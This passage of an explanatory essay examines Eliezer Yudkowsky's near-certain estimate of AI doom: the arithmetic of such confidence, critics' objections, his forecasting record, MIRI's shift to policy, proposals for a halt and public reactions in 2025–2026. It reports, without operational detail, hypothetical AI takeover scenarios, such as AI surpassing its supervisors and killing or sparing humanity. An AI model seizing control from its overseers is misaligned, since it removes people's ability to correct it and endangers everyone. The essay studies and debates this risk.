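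On the same scale, moving from 20% to 99% takes 8.6 bits of evidence, which multiplies the odds of doom by nearly 400. The evidence would have to be about 400 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Several weaker considerations could add up to that, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

### Objections to so much confidence

Karnofsky doubts anyone who puts the risk below 10% or above 90%. He finds several arguments for disaster plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. One is that AI may suddenly surpass its supervisors before they have an aligned system of roughly human ability. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field barely grows and discovers nothing surprising.

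In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky also questioned whether a takeover would kill everyone. He reminded listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic, and said that an expanding AI might give up very little by leaving people one planet. He had tried and failed to understand why MIRI was so sure that everyone would die. Yudkowsky argues that people could interfere and that an AI would have other uses for their resources. These reasons explain why it might kill them, but they don't show that it would refuse to give up a little to spare them, so extinction should get a somewhat lower probability than takeover.

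A commenter on Soares's response to Carlsmith found Yudkowsky's claims about alignment credible but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of them, given how confused the concepts are and that nobody yet knows how to build the systems in question. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none. He even thinks that a non-expert who finishes their book equally pessimistic has made a mistake. This concession is important because it means that the last stretch towards 99% rests on experience that readers can't examine.

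Other informed people give far lower numbers. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. The organizers paid participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, October 2026) reports on a newer project in which AI systems make the forecasts. The forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people was below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

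None of these questions is the same as Yudkowsky's, which assumes that someone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods. But that difference explains only part of the gap between their estimates and his. A researcher who gave the survey's median answer could accept a conditional risk of 99% only if they saw about a 5% chance of anyone building superintelligence that way within a hundred years. Most of these researchers probably also reject the 99% figure. Their disagreement should lower an outsider's confidence in it, though superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress.

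Christiano's estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In 2022 he put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at about 20%, with extinction slightly less likely. In 2023 people on X quoted him as giving a 50% chance that AI kills everyone. He explained that this figure was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, in any way, within ten years of building human-level AI. His guess for an irreversible loss of control to AI was still 10–20%. In November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but the statement includes no percentage, and some people would call 20% high. It also concerns takeover, which he doesn't equate with extinction.

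Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on any such figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a sound method of producing one and find none. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have a physical model of impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record.

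Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't help here. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. Someone could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone detecting it from their scores.

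Their argument counts against confident estimates of 1% as well as 99%. A reader commented that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't confidently say that restricting AI is unnecessary either, but they put the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions. In a recent interview that Harford quotes, Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

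Yudkowsky has his own objections to p(doom) and could accept much of this. He and Soares call their conditional claim "an easy call" and compare it with predicting that a person will lose to Stockfish at chess, where one can be sure of the result without foreseeing the moves. But people are sure about Stockfish because it has beaten so many opponents. No one has observed a superintelligence, so the prediction about it is only as reliable as the theory behind it.

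### Yudkowsky's forecasts and bets

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (bmg, 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, given his record. Garfinkel called his own choice of examples cherry-picked, and considered two of them fairly clear-cut. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 70% that nanotechnology would cause human extinction, and expected this to happen between 2003 and 2015. In 2001 he thought his own team would build a transformative AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties or younger when he made these predictions, and he has since acknowledged that both were mistakes.

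The nanotechnology forecast resembles his present one most closely, because he concluded that a technology that didn't yet exist would probably cause extinction. It counts somewhat against his judgement at the time. But one miss at 70% isn't damning, and if a forecast of extinction were correct, nobody would survive to credit him with it.

Garfinkel's more disputable example is Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in a sudden jump, in one place and without much computing power. Large language models have needed enormous amounts of computing power. But in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected simple designs to work across many subjects, while Hanson expected AI to need many specialized systems. Language models fit Yudkowsky's view better on this point. He has also underestimated deep learning, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-4 had got further than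 he thought scaling would take it.

Yudkowsky predicted AI progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, better than Christiano did. In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would achieve a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit for giving the result at least twice Christiano's probability. Both men had still thought it unlikely, and Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit if no AI had succeeded. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI can improve at mathematics, but it isn't direct evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

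In 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings after the world ended. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom by then is 50%. But he has the use of the money for thirteen years, and someone who could earn 5.5% a year above inflation would break even if the chance were zero, so the terms are very weak evidence of what he believed. If he loses, his conditional estimate will still be untested unless someone has built a superintelligence by 2030.

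## What the estimate has changed

Yudkowsky's pessimism has most clearly affected his own institute, MIRI, which lost hope of solving alignment in time and began campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Outside MIRI, most of the evidence comes from people describing their own reactions or guessing at other people's.

### Reactions to "Death With Dignity"

Some people working on AI safety found the April 2022 post demoralising. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the LessWrong user landfish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed, but found the slogan depressing. A web search for the phrase returned results about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, which suggests accepting death rather than fighting it. Landfish proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who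 is losing badly identifies the cards that could still win the game (the "outs") and plans around drawing one, however unlikely that is. Landfish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but that the new name would keep more people working.

According to landfish, an unnamed leading alignment researcher said that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation, though landfish wasn't sure how large the effect was.

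Several commenters thought the new slogan was risky too. A Magic player can often work out what the outs are, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, and someone who wrongly thinks they've found the only one may do something reckless. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's wording as a practical way to choose between plans. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified.

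Another danger was that people would adopt Yudkowsky's number without checking his reasons. In an essay on deference published the same year, Garfinkel addressed how much trust Yudkowsky's record deserved.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI had mostly done technical research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and the staff spent the next two years looking for better plans. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that governments might act.

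The new hope came from the events of 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom), a question Yudkowsky dislikes. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan looked worse. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later.

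Lisa Thiergart of MIRI did not agree with the change. She wrote in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that technical evidence would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and feared that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage people with new ideas.

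Another commenter worried that if alignment research seemed to be succeeding a few years later, even if the progress weren't real, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Orthonormal, the LessWrong user who blamed "Death With Dignity" for the p(doom) habit, replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Another of MIRI's defenders conceded that they would be much less supportive of government intervention if they thought researchers might solve alignment in time.

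### The case for a halt

In the TIME essay of March 2023, Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he thought solving the problem could take thirty years. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computer clusters used for training, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if stopping the training runs required it.

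Critics called this a recipe for war. Soares still defends the use of force. He said in an interview that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He compared this to American strikes on Iranian enrichment sites. Other critics argued that engineers make technology safe by building it and seeing how it fails, so a pause would teach them little. Yudkowsky answers that nobody would survive a failure of superintelligence to learn from it.

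The size of his estimate matters because it determines how much ordinary safety measures can reduce the risk. If regulation doubled the odds of surviving superintelligence, someone who had put the risk at 10% would lower it to about 5%, while someone who had put it at 99% would lower it only to about 98%. Even measures that multiplied the odds of survival by 16 would leave the second person at about 86%. With an estimate that high, the only policy that helps much is not building superintelligence.

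A halt would also have drawbacks. Some readers of the essay thought advanced AI might cure ageing, in which case a thirty-year delay could lead to about 1.9 billion deaths that AI would have prevented. That assumption is generous, since it counts nearly everyone who would die in those years. But 1.9 billion is just under a quarter of the people now alive, so for someone who counts only those people, a halt that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if the risk were 99% but not if it were 10%. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could favour a halt at 10% or far less. Near certainty makes the case for a halt much easier, but people can favour one without it. Axios made a similar point, that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug.

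Yudkowsky thought governments were very unlikely to adopt his proposal, and none has. He was encouraged because friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI.

### The book and its readers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In a December appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with the book's authors had received millions of views. It didn't say how many copies had sold, but said producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned. Endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

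Reviewers disagreed sharply about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari praised its clarity and found its conclusions "hard to swallow", but thought people who care what happens to humanity had a duty to read it. A writer for the *New Statesman* (2025) said Yudkowsky was not "a serious person". Stephen Marche wrote in the *New York Times* that reading the book was like being with annoying college students "while they try mushrooms for the first time", as quoted in Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). Albergotti couldn't see how anyone could disprove the book's thesis, but still thought extinction very unlikely. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares explained well how little AI companies understand their own models.

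The mathematician Timothy Gowers had avoided the book, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he didn't want. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recounts that he finished it within 24 hours, found it better than he had expected, and rewrote a planned essay largely as a response to it. But he had already decided to think harder about extinction after another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new AI safety institute, and the book helped him organize his thoughts.

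The book's effect on politicians is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted on its first anniversary that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. MIRI said in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it didn't name them and admitted that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. A MIRI employee said the book "feels like a slam dunk" when a reader of the appeal asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes and how it could tell.

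MIRI has at least made its request more specific. Its governance team published a draft treaty alongside the book and later expanded it into a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. The team was still working on practical details, such as how to verify what chips are used for and what laws verification would require.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the post had over 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions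 of People. This Is Not Okay* suggests that some heard this reply as a threat. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators the following week.

Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets, according to Gizmodo, whose article expressed astonishment at the size of the reaction. Harford wondered whether people reacted so strongly because the Hugging Face hack had already unsettled them, or because of Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

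No source appears to credit Yudkowsky with starting the dispute. Axios doesn't mention him, and Gizmodo compared Coxon's attitude to that of a new book by the journalist Robert Wright. The nearest link is through Soares, MIRI's president, whom Coxon contacted shortly before resigning. Soares suggested that he think about organizing his coworkers instead, and now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice. Coxon evidently wanted Soares' opinion, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky's arguments moved him to resign.

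It is easier to show that the dispute brought attention to Yudkowsky and Soares. Gioino writes that Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since Coxon's post. Shendruk (2026) responded to Hubinger in *Stop trusting the extinction math* with a table of well-known people's p(doom)s that includes Yudkowsky's ">95%". But Hubinger's 10% was the number that alarmed the public, probably because it came from a senior employee of a company that builds the technology.

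Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. In October the podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked him whether humanity was more likely than not to be gone within ten years. Soares answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Unlike the book's title, this forecast is unconditional, so he must also think someone will probably build superintelligence within the decade. He added that he doesn't consider the outcome inevitable.

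### Whether the warnings did harm

Critics say Yudkowsky helped create the industry he wants to stop. MIRI's original goal, in 2000, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky is one of OpenAI's harshest critics. If Altman was right, the influence came from Yudkowsky's earlier work rather than the estimate, because DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, years before Yudkowsky's statements of near certainty in 2021 and 2022.

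Critics also argue that extreme predictions make concern about extinction from AI easier to dismiss, and the scornful reviews give this some support. When Albergotti asked Yudkowsky about sounding alarmist, he accepted that it might turn some people off, but said that someone "has to say what's actually happening and then see how the world responds".

Other researchers have been ridiculed despite giving more moderate numbers. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls that the audience at a book talk laughed when he asked why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. Wennerberg thinks Hubinger announced possible extinction like "a fun little factoid". He also criticizes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a chance of perhaps 20% that AI misalignment would kill people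 or otherwise end normal life within a year. Wennerberg thinks Shlegeris obscured the danger with dry qualifications. He prefers the protest group Stop AI's "AI WILL KILL US ALL" posters because their point is at least clear.

Others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Shendruk points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including deepfake fraud and a driverless car that struck a child. Harford's concern extends to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

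Lennard's suspicion about executives' motives applies poorly to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down their companies. He could still distract people from present harms without meaning to, but Lennard, Shendruk and Harford present no data on whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about those harms. Axios reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before September, and expects the fear of extinction to add to the industry's political problems.
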